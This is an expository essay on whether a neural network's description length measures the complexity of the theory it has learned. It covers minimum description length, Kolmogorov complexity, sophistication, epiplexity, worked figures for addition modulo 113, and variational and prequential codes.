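# Does the description length of a neural network measure the complexity of the theory it has learned?

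## Weights, functions, theories and codes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, and training sets those constants from examples. The trained network often predicts new examples well, although nobody wrote down the rule it applies. Description length, a term from information theory, is the number of bits needed to specify an object in a stated code. Researchers have applied it to neural networks since the 1990s, mostly to explain why a network with far more constants than training examples can still do well on new data. A more ambitious reading is that a network's description length measures how complicated its internal account of the data is. A network that had learned a short law would then have a shorter description than one that had stored a long list of cases.

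Whether the measure can bear that reading depends a good deal on which object one measures, and in which code.

### What training leaves behind

The adjustable constants are the network's parameters, and most of them are weights. A unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes predictions on the training examples, a formula called the training loss measures how bad the predictions are, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat, often thousands of times.

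A network with a low training loss may have memorised the training answers and fail elsewhere, or it may have generalised, so that it also gets held-out examples right. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) divides the information a model holds about its training data, measured in bits, into information about that particular dataset and information about the process that generated it. Only the second counts as generalisation. A correct output does not show which kind the model used, because a language model can return the right sum of two numbers whether or not that sum was in its training text.

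### Why a probability is also a code length

Many networks output a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities can be used to build a code. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the correct answers to a receiver who already has the questions and a copy of the network. The two can agree to use shorter codewords for answers to which the network gives higher probabilities. If four answers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. In general, an answer with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits.

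Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the most important observation of his text. Every probability distribution yields a code with these lengths, up to rounding, and every such code yields a distribution. This works because short codewords are limited in the same way as high probabilities. There are only two codewords of one bit and four of two bits, just as at most two outcomes can have probability 1/2 or more and at most four can have 1/4 or more. The usual training loss for such networks, the sum of log(1/p) over the correct answers, is therefore a message length. A network that gives 113 answers equal probability needs 6.82 bits per answer, while one that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 needs about 0.015.

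The parties have to fix the code before they see the data. Otherwise, as Grünwald points out, they could assign the codeword "1" to any sequence of 10,000 coin tosses after seeing it. A code chosen in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences of a given length by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on fair coin tosses is below one in a million. Substantial compression is therefore evidence of a real regularity.

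### The shortest program and the two-part message

The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Grünwald illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from fair coin tosses, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. The third is also random but has four times as many 0s as 1s, so its shortest program is about 7,200 bits long. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

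Two facts limit the use of Kolmogorov complexity. First, it depends on the language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of an object's shortest programs differ by at most a constant, because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other. The constant is the same for every object, so it hardly matters for gigabytes of data but can easily exceed the length of a law that fits on one line. Second, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compression gives an upper bound, since a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, but a lower bound is much harder to prove.

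The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a workable version of the idea. In its simplest form the sender transmits a two-part code: first a hypothesis H, then the data D encoded with the help of H. MDL selects the hypothesis that makes the total shortest:

L(H) + L(D given H)

In Grünwald's physical example, a table lists the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can send the table itself, or send the few coefficients of Newton's law, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. The second message is shorter. A more elaborate formula would reduce the deviations further but take more bits to state, and past some point the extra bits in the formula outnumber the bits saved on the deviations.

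The second term is uncontroversial, since it is log2(1/p), where p is the probability the hypothesis assigns to the data. The first term is harder to settle because a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and the two-part recipe doesn't specify which code to use. Rissanen and others later developed refined versions of MDL that avoid encoding single hypotheses, but anyone who wants to state the size of one trained network still has to choose how to encode it. When H is a few hundred thousand real numbers, there are many candidate codes, and they give very different lengths.

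### Four objects with a size

The complexity of a trained network may mean the complexity of any of four things. The weights are a list of numbers in a file. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the weights compute. The mechanism is how the network gets from input to output, that is, what its parts represent and how they combine. This is the learned theory, if the network has learned one. The generating law is the rule or process in the world that produced the data. The literature also studies more than one object. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that one tradition compresses weights and another compresses internal representations, and that the two have developed separately although both use the word "compression".

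Different weights can compute the same function, even in a network with a single ReLU unit. If the unit has input weight 3 and output weight 2, rescaling them by doubling the first and halving the second leaves every output unchanged. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, also changes the stored weights without changing the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proved that, for common feedforward designs, rescaling and reordering are the only very smooth transformations that preserve the function for every setting of the weights. A particular network can allow other changes. For example, if a unit's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any value without affecting the function.

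Different mechanisms can also compute the same function. The logical function XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One can compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", which is a different sequence of operations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count 56 such formulas up to three operations deep. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and searched it exhaustively for parts that reproduce its behaviour perfectly when run alone. They found 85, and each could be interpreted as a logic circuit in hundreds of ways on average. So their criteria did not identify a single mechanism, even though they could inspect the whole network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks learned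 more than one algorithm for the same arithmetic task.

The training data do not even determine which function a network learns. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) compares trained and hand-set transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The comparison uses a code that gives weights a shorter description when they cluster around a few values. A network trained from random weights to minimise its total length in this code got every training example right, but only 60.4 per cent of the test strings of unfamiliar length, and its weights took about 2.8 million bits to encode. A network with weights set by hand, with the help of a compiler that turns programs into transformers, was right on both sets, and its weights took about 870 bits. The optimiser did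 not find this shorter description, so a trained network's long description may reflect the search that produced it at least as much as the difficulty of the task.

The gap between a learned model and the law that generated the data is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because MDL does not need such a law to exist. Rissanen held that there are only data and models, and that "noise" is whatever the current model fails to compress. Grünwald gives an example in which there is a law. The data follow y = exp(x) plus noise, and the hypotheses are polynomials. As data accumulate, MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree, and their predictions on a bounded interval get arbitrarily close to the truth. The selected model keeps growing, while the law can still be written in a few symbols. This happens because polynomials are a poor language for describing exponentials, not because MDL has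 failed. A neural network's weights may likewise be a poor language for describing many short laws.

### Addition modulo 113

All of these sizes can be compared on one small task, addition modulo 113. The inputs are two numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so an experimenter can train a network on some and test it on all the rest. The task is often used to study grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

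Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task, with 128 values representing each number and 512 hidden units. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, used the same dimensions and trained on 20 per cent of the pairs, about 2,554 questions. Leaving out a few hundred biases, a network of this shape has about 226,000 parameters: about 131,000 in the hidden layer, 65,500 in the attention layer (which brings the two numbers together), and 29,000 to read the symbols in and write the answer out.

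| What one writes down | How one counts it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, as (a+b)%113 | 9 characters at 8 bits, plus the constant for the language | 72 + constant |
| The answers in the training set | 2,554 × log2 113 | about 17,400 |
| The answers to every question | 12,769 × log2 113 | about 87,000 |
| The weights | 226,000 × 32 | about 7 million |

The two middle rows assume that the receiver already has the questions in an agreed order and knows nothing about addition. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) counts the labels in a very similar way and notes that arithmetic may have a far more compact description than this count suggests.

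In a two-part code for the training answers, pure guessing has an L(H) near zero and an L(D given H) of 17,400 bits. A lookup table of the answers has an L(H) of 17,400 bits and an L(D given H) of zero, so it achieves no compression, as DeMoss and colleagues say of such tables in general. The rule takes 72 bits plus a constant. A trained network that answers every question correctly takes about 7 million bits, some 400 times as many as guessing. Taken at face value, these totals make guessing the better hypothesis under MDL, even though the network has solved the problem. The weights would beat guessing on the training set only if the sender could compress them to under 0.08 bits per parameter.

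Using 32 bits per parameter is a crude code, but the obvious redundancies explain little of the excess. The 512 hidden units can be listed in 512! orders without changing the function the network computes, so about 3,875 bits of the file record an arbitrary order. Each unit's weights can also be rescaled without changing the function, which makes one number per unit redundant, or about 16,400 bits in all. Together these come to less than 0.3 per cent of the file. The file's length also cannot be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or one that has generalised from one that has memorised, because it is the same in every case.

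Another approach is to measure how much the parameters can store. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye found about 0.785 bits per parameter using small two-layer transformers and random labels. Neither figure comes from the network in the table, but if they are roughly right for it, it could store between 180,000 and 810,000 bits, at least twice as many as the complete table of answers requires. A network need not use all this capacity, however. In Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set generalised straight away.

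The 72-bit figure is also doubtful, because it assumes a language that already has numerals, addition and remainders. The network starts with none of these. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 57 comes after 56. Specifying which of the 113 symbols stands for which number takes log2(113!), or about 610 bits. The rule is therefore several times longer than the line of code when measured from the network's starting point, even without counting the bits needed to describe addition.

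None of these numbers measures the size of the mechanism the network learned. The 72 bits describe the generating law in a language suited to it. The 17,400 bits describe the training answers and the 87,000 bits describe the function, both for a receiver who has not noticed the pattern. The 7 million bits describe a file. Theorists have proposed quantities that might come closer, such as sophistication, which is the length of the structural part of an object's shortest description, and epiplexity, which is the length of the best compressing model for an observer with limited computing power. For a network that adds correctly modulo 113, it is not obvious whether such a measure should be close to 72 bits, close to 7 million, or somewhere in between.

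## What the complexity of a theory could mean

For the network that adds modulo 113, the candidate sizes range from 72 bits to about 7 million bits. Choosing among them requires a definition of a theory's complexity. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have proposed several definitions, which differ mainly in what counts as noise and how much computing time is allowed.

### Separating the law from the particulars

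In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

where U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. As a measure of theories it has an obvious defect, which is that random strings score highest, although there is no theory in a record of coin tosses.

*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, gives the example of a short program that reproduces a series of astronomical observations. One part of the program contains the laws of gravity, and the other contains the details of the particular observations. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call these meaningful and accidental information. The complexity of the theory would then be the length of the meaningful part, if there were a principled way to separate the two.

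Kolmogorov proposed one in 1974. Treat any finite set S of strings that contains x as a model of x. Someone who knows S still needs up to log2|S| bits to pick out x, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The structure function gives the smallest possible remainder when the model itself may take at most α bits to describe:

h_x(α) = min { log2|S| : S contains x, K(S) ≤ α }

The curve falls as α rises, because a longer description can specify a smaller set. At first, an extra bit in the model may shorten the remainder by many bits. Past some point, each extra bit shortens it by only one, and the model is just encoding noise.

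Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel developed in the late 1980s, is roughly the length of the model at that point. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version:

soph(x) = min { K(S) : K(x given S) > log2|S| − c }

Here c is a small tolerance. The condition requires x to be a typical member of S, which means that no program can produce x from S if it is much shorter than the number giving x's position in a list of S.

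Let x be Grünwald's lopsided random sequence, with 2,000 1s among its 10,000 bits. The set of all 10,000-bit strings has a short description, but x is not typical of it, because x needs only about 7,200 bits and a typical member needs 10,000. The set of 10,000-bit strings with exactly 2,000 1s takes only slightly longer to describe, and x is typical of it, because its members need about 7,213 bits each. x is also typical of the set that contains only x, but that set takes about 7,200 bits to describe. The set with exactly 2,000 1s therefore has the shortest description of any set of which x is typical, so the sophistication of x is small.

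But nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L. A similar limit applies to sophistication, and Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. The definition also puts no cap on running time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has megabytes of weights. Yet a short program containing the rules of chess and the training algorithm can regenerate such weights, given enough time, so by this standard AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

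Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity, from 1996, takes the same approach but uses probability distributions instead of sets. Let H(E) be the entropy of a distribution E, which is the average code length for its outcomes. Effective complexity is the smallest K(E) among the distributions for which x is typical and K(E) + H(E) is close to its minimum. It has the same problems as sophistication, and the user must also decide which regularities matter, such as the cat or the film grain in a photograph of a cat.

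### Running time and memory

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures time instead of length:

depth(x) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x, length of p ≤ K(x) + b }

Allowing b extra bits admits programs that are nearly the shortest, which makes the result less sensitive to a single odd program. Repetitive strings and random ones are both shallow. A loop prints the repetitive string quickly, and the shortest program for the random string contains the string itself. The first million digits of π are deeper, because a short program has to do a lot of arithmetic to produce them. The first billion digits are deeper still, although they need no further theory of π. Depth is also more sensitive to the choice of computer than Kolmogorov complexity is. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that a different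 machine can multiply depth, not just add a constant to it.

*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) relates depth and sophistication through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time any halting n-bit program can run and grows faster than every computable function. Apart from small adjustments to the tolerances, a string's depth is the Busy Beaver function of its sophistication. Even a moderately sophisticated string would therefore take an extremely long time to compute from its shortest descriptions, which helps explain why examples of such strings are so hard to find.

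James Crutchfield and Karl Young took a different approach in 1989. Their statistical complexity applies to a process that emits symbols indefinitely. Put two past sequences in the same state whenever they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. These states make up the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as possible, and its statistical complexity is the average information needed to say which state it is in:

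C = sum over states s of p(s) × log2(1/p(s))

A fair coin has a single state because its past doesn't help predict its future, so its statistical complexity C is 0. The sequence 010101… has two equally likely states, so C is 1 bit. C measures the memory a process uses, which can differ greatly from the length of its rule. A process that repeats a block of 1,024 random bits and one that repeats 1,023 zeros followed by a 1 both have 1,024 equally likely states, so C is 10 bits for each, although the second is much easier to describe.

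### Epiplexity and the limits of the observer

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The definition starts with a time limit T and the data X, a random variable over strings of n bits. In machine learning, X is usually a whole dataset rather than a single example.

An allowed program P must be able to do two things within T(n) steps. Given a string, it must return the probability it assigns to that string, and given a supply of random bits, it must produce a sample with those same probabilities. Among all such programs, take the one that makes the expected two-part code shortest:

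P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, E is the average over X, and the shorter program wins a tie. The two terms then have separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log2(1/P*(X))]

Epiplexity is the length of the part that describes the model in the shortest message possible within the time limit. Time-bounded entropy is the length of the rest of the message, which encodes the noise. A conditional version gives the program some inputs, such as images, and counts only the information it needs to predict the labels.

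For uniformly random strings of n bits, a program that gives every string equal probability has some small constant length c, and the total message is n + c bits. No program can bring the second term below n bits on average, so the epiplexity is at most c bits.

A more revealing case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. For a secure generator, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can tell the output from true randomness more than a negligible fraction of the time. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. An unlimited observer would find only k bits of randomness in the output, because it could try every seed. For polynomial-time observers, Finzi and colleagues proved that

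time-bounded entropy > n − 2 − nε
epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where ε is the best advantage any such observer has in telling the output from random bits. The proof idea is that code length can serve as a test of randomness. If a fast program could compress the generator's outputs well below n bits, anyone could compute the code length of a string and use it to tell these outputs from truly random strings, which hardly ever compress. The generator would then not be secure.

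The theorem applies when the seed is newly drawn. If the seed is fixed, the program can contain it, and the best message for that one string is the generator plus its seed, which leaves nothing else to encode. The epiplexity is then about k bits, even though the string looks the same to a fast observer.

Assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, Finzi and colleagues also proved that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. This result is weak, since for a million bits of data it guarantees only about 20 bits of structure, up to a constant factor. As with sophistication, there is a wide gap between what theorists can prove and what they expect of real data.

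Epiplexity typically grows with the amount of data, because a larger dataset justifies a more detailed model, so it may keep rising even if the law behind the data stays the same. It is also defined by the data and the time limit, not by any particular network. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static quantity that does not depend on how learning is carried out. A trained network may have found a much worse program than P*. The transformer that needed 2.8 million bits to check for an odd number of 1s is an example.

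*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the same word for the mutual information between a learner's internal state and a variable Z that describes the hidden structure of its environment. This is the number of bits by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about Z, and it is closer to what a particular learner knows. But someone has to specify Z, and the measure cannot exceed Z's entropy. A law that holds in every environment adds nothing to that entropy, so learning it adds zero bits.

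### The definitions on four objects

The table compares the measures on a repeating string, a random string, the output of a secure generator with a fresh k-bit seed, and a board in Conway's Game of Life t steps after a random start. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. In the table, "small" means a constant, apart from the few bits needed to state numbers such as n and t.

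| Measure | 0101… (n bits) | Random (n bits) | Generator output (n bits) | Game of Life board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | small | about n | at most about k | at most about the size of the starting board |
| Sophistication, effective complexity | small | small | small | small |
| Logical depth | low | low | up to the generator's running time | up to t updates of the board |
| Statistical complexity | 1 bit | 0 | up to k bits | up to the entropy of the board |
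| Epiplexity | small | small | small | small with enough time, possibly large without |

Statistical complexity requires the generator and the game to run indefinitely, with each whole board counted as one symbol. Epiplexity requires an observer that sees the starting board and has to predict the later one.

The definitions differ most on the Game of Life. An observer with time to apply the rule t times needs only the rule to predict the board after t steps. An observer without that time can still do better than guessing by learning the patterns that recur on the board, such as blocks that stay still, gliders that move one cell diagonally every four steps, and the results of their collisions. A catalogue of these patterns is longer than the rule. Finzi and colleagues argue that the best catalogue keeps growing with the board, so the gap in epiplexity between the two observers has no limit.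 They have not proved this, although they saw a similar result in transformers trained on a one-dimensional relative of the game.

If they are right, the best theory for a limited observer can be much longer than the law that produced the data. That counts against using epiplexity to measure the complexity of the law, but it may be an advantage for measuring the complexity of the learned theory, because a network with a fixed number of layers is a limited observer in this sense.

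### Grue and the choice of language

All these program lengths depend on the programming language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that even the simplicity of a word like "green" depends on the language. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps green and blue, the definition of "green" has to mention the date.

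Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an arithmetical example. A function on the integers from 0 to 18 maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The natural guess is f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, reduced modulo 19, fits these values just as well and maps 0 to 9. One can put the line in a family of 361 straight lines, and the cubic in a family of 361 cubics that share its two leading terms. Because the families are the same size, counting alternatives gives no reason to prefer the line.

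The usual answer is the invariance theorem, which says that a string's description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, here called C, that doesn't depend on the string. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the order of choices matters. If the two languages are fixed first, the difference per symbol goes to zero as the string grows, but if the string is fixed first, the languages can be chosen to make the difference arbitrarily large. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls language dependence the main limitation of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, since one can choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity on finite data. A language could even have a one-bit instruction for running the trained modular adder, which would reduce the network's description from 7 million bits to one.

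The ranking of two theories cannot reverse if their lengths differ by more than 2C, because each length can shift by at most C. Two laws of 72 and 100 bits differ by 28 bits, so C would have to be less than 14 bits, and hardly any interpreter is that short.

Much of the debate concerns Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) reply that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that one can make any sequence long by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. Solomonoff induction is not computable, but its defenders answer that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that defenders who rely on these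 approximations can no longer say that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, because the approximations need not converge on the same predictions as data accumulate.

Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible information is from an "information vantage point", meaning a universal computer together with everything the observer already has, rather than how simple it is in absolute terms. Depending on what they already have, someone who needs the text of *Hamlet* may have to receive all of it, a compressed file, or only the words "Text of Hamlet". Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no predictor can do much better than Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point, unless the predictor's code contains extra information about the data. Sterkenburg is sceptical of such programmes because any computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language. The advice to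 prefer simplicity is therefore empty until someone justifies the choice of language, which requires arguing about which assumptions suit the problem.

These replies have some force as accounts of prediction, but they help less with measuring the size of a theory. The choice of language matters most for short objects, and a theory is short and does not grow with the amount of data. Measuring relative to an observer with more background knowledge makes the problem worse. For an observer with a physics library, general relativity is two words long, and that length reflects how new the theory is to the observer rather than how complicated it is. The workable approach is to fix a modest language before measuring anything, state which one it is, and trust only large differences.

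Whether simpler theories are more likely to be right is a separate dispute, because a network's description length could measure the size of its theory well even if Occam's razor had no justification. Daniel Herrmann argued that learning theory supports "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour the most complex hypotheses, just as well as the usual kind. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that his analysis omits parts of the definition that exclude such algorithms. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024), Sterkenburg defends a qualified preference for simple classes of hypotheses. Simple classes come with better guarantees, but the guarantees are relative to the chosen class, so we still need prior knowledge to judge whether the class suits the problem.

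### Axioms, entities and derivations

People also call a theory simple for largely unrelated reasons. It may have few axioms, assume few kinds of entity, or allow short derivations. In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that one axiom and one rule of inference suffice for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Textbooks use more axioms because proofs from Nicod's axiom are long and hard to follow.

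The Game of Life has the same tradeoff. The bare theory has two kinds of cell and one rule, but predicting the board at step 1,000 takes 1,000 updates. A theory that adds blocks, gliders and their collisions has more kinds of entity and takes longer to state, but its derivations are far shorter. The length of the shortest program measures something like the length of the axioms only, and logical depth measures only the derivations. Epiplexity is the length of the axioms when derivations must fit a time limit. None of these measures counts kinds of entity directly, although the states in statistical complexity are fairly close to kinds of entity.

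A trained network has to produce an answer in a fixed number of operations, so it may hold many shortcuts where a physicist would write one equation. Its theory would then be more complex to state than the physicist's, but its derivations would be simpler.

### Four tests for a measure

A good measure of the theory inside a network should pass four tests, which the modular adder can illustrate.

The *ordering* requirement is that simpler theories score lower. For example, a network that adds modulo 113 should score lower than one that adds when the first number is even and uses a longer formula when it is odd. Logical depth fails this requirement on the digits of π, and statistical complexity fails it on the repeating blocks.

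*Encoding.* A measure should assign a theory the same size however the weights encode it. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights from 3 and 2 to 6 and 1, as in the earlier example, doesn't change the function but raises the sum of the squared weights from 13 to 37. The sum fails this test unless we choose a standard scaling first. No measure can be independent of every language, so the test covers only different encodings of one mechanism within a language fixed in advance.

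A measure of a theory's complexity should not count random errors or stored facts. If an experimenter replaces 100 of the training answers with random ones and the network memorises them, it has stored about 682 more bits but learned no more arithmetic. Kolmogorov complexity fails this test because it counts those bits. Epiplexity can be unstable, for example when the data are one fixed block of 1,024 random bits repeated a thousand times. A program that contains the block is about 1,024 bits long and leaves nothing else to encode. A program that specifies only that some block repeats is short, but leaves 1,024 bits to encode. The two totals are equal to within a small constant, so a difference of a few bits between programming languages can decide whether the block counts as structure.

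A measure of a theory's complexity should rise when the network learns an additional law. If a network that adds modulo 113 also learns to multiply, the measure should rise. If it learns to subtract, the rise should be small, because subtracting b is the same as adding 113 − b. This test applies only when the new law doesn't replace older ones. Newton's theory of gravity covered both falling bodies and planets, which had needed separate laws, and a measure may rightly fall when a learner makes a step like that. The parameter count fails the test because the designer sets it before training.

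## Parameter counts, compressed weights and codes that replay training

The simplest description length for a trained network is its parameter count multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. As with the modular adder, this length is usually far greater than that of the list of training answers. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, give the example of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Its labels take 166,000 bits to encode without a model, and a network with a million parameters takes about 200 times as many.

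Researchers have found much shorter codes. Some compress the trained weights, while others omit the weights and have the receiver repeat the training.

### Compressing the finished weights

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, so only the rest need storing. Low-rank methods replace a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million entries, but a 1,000 by 10 table and a 10 by 1,000 table have 20,000 between them. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a few values. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best methods quantise large language models to 4 bits per parameter or fewer with only a minor loss in performance.

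All three methods start from the finished weights and measure how many numbers remain and how precisely each is stored. The result still grows with the size of the network, whatever the network has learned. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of billions of parameters trained on only a few data points. The random seed for its starting weights, the training program and the data points together form a very short description of the network. But its weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and rounding them too coarsely changes the outputs. A weight compressor therefore uses most of its bits to encode the random starting weights.

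Chunyuan Li and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from random weights and letting training move them only within a random low-dimensional subspace. The receiver can regenerate the starting weights and the subspace from a seed, so the sender transmits only one number per dimension. A small image classifier needed 290 dimensions to reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Blier and Ollivier calculate that this takes 9,280 bits at 32 bits per number, before counting the bits needed to correct the classifier's mistakes. This short description sacrifices accuracy, since good networks get over 99 per cent of these digits right.

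### The variational code

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp applied a code that adjusts the precision of each weight. For every weight the sender specifies a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the distribution can be broad where the exact value hardly matters. Call the distribution over all the weights β, and let α be a prior distribution that both parties agree on in advance. The message length is

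L_var = KL(β‖α) + average over w drawn from β of [ sum over i of log2(1/p_w(y_i given x_i)) ]

where p_w(y_i given x_i) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct answer y_i for the input x_i. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = average of log2(Q(x)/P(x)) over x drawn from Q

This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from Q with a code designed for P, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. If both distributions are bell curves centred on zero, a weight that can vary as widely as the prior allows needs no extra bits, and a weight whose distribution is 16 times narrower than the prior needs about 3.3. The local learning coefficient, from statistical theory, is based on the similar idea that a network is simpler if its weights have more room to vary.

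The variational code was the first of these to beat a plain list of answers. Blier and Ollivier used it to compress the MNIST labels from 199,000 bits to between 22,000 and 24,000, and the CIFAR-10 labels from 166,000 to 89,000. But the networks with the shortest codes were small, and on CIFAR-10 they classified only 62 to 67 per cent of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary training reaches over 90 per cent. Blier and Ollivier could not fully explain this. Several priors gave similar results, so they suspected that the simple distributions they used for β poorly fitted the true range of good weights. The choice of prior is still arbitrary in principle. Shaw and colleagues address this with a family of variational codes that they proved asymptotically optimal for one type of transformer.

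When Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, the variational code was no shorter than the plain list of labels, and the weights carried no information. They concluded that no learning had occurred. This is true of a network trained to minimise this code, because storing a random label adds at least as many bits to the description of the weights as it removes from the description of the labels. Ordinary training does not minimise this code, so the same network fits the random labels and its weights then contain them.

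### The prequential code

A prequential code sends no weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program, and the receiver has the inputs but not the answers. The sender encodes the first answer using the untrained network's probabilities. Both parties then train their copies on it, and the sender encodes the second answer using the updated network, and so on. The total is

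L_preq = sum over i of log2(1/p_(i−1)(y_i given x_i))

where p_(i−1) is the network trained on the first i − 1 answers. At the end the receiver has all the answers and an exact copy of the trained network. In practice, researchers retrain after each block of examples instead of after each example.

The table gives Blier and Ollivier's figures for the different codes. Those marked "over" leave out the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes.

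| Code | MNIST labels (bits) | CIFAR-10 labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, no model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
| Random subspace | over 9,280 | over 92,800 |
| Variational | 22,000–24,000 | 89,000 |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The prequential networks were also the most accurate, classifying 99.5 per cent of test images correctly on MNIST and about 93 per cent on CIFAR-10. This code is short whenever the network predicts new examples well after seeing only a few, even if the network has many parameters. Its length therefore depends on the whole training procedure. On CIFAR-10, adding altered copies of the training images and using batch normalisation shortened the code for the same architecture. Early mistakes also add permanently to the total length. One large network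 did better than guessing on new images after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 before its total fell below that of the plain list.

Noise in the data inflates the code much more. Qiu and colleagues split its expected length into two parts:

expected L_preq = entropy of the data + sum over steps of KL(true distribution‖network)

The second part shrinks at each step as the network improves, but the first keeps growing at a steady rate even if the network already predicts as well as possible. This hardly matters for digit labels, because the digit is nearly always clear from the image, but it matters a great deal for text, because many different words could come next in most sentences.

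### The area above the final loss

The prequential code length is the area under the curve of a network's loss on each new example, plotted against the number of examples seen so far. The part of this area below the level where the loss finally settles looks like noise that the network never learned to predict. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the remaining area, above the final loss, as the description length of the final network.

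For example, if a network learning addition modulo 113 guesses the first 1,000 answers and gets every later one right, each guess adds 6.82 bits, so the area is 6,820 bits. That is about a thousandth of the length of the network's weights and less than half the length of the training answers. But it measures how many examples the network needed, so a network that learned the same rule from 500 examples would score half as much.

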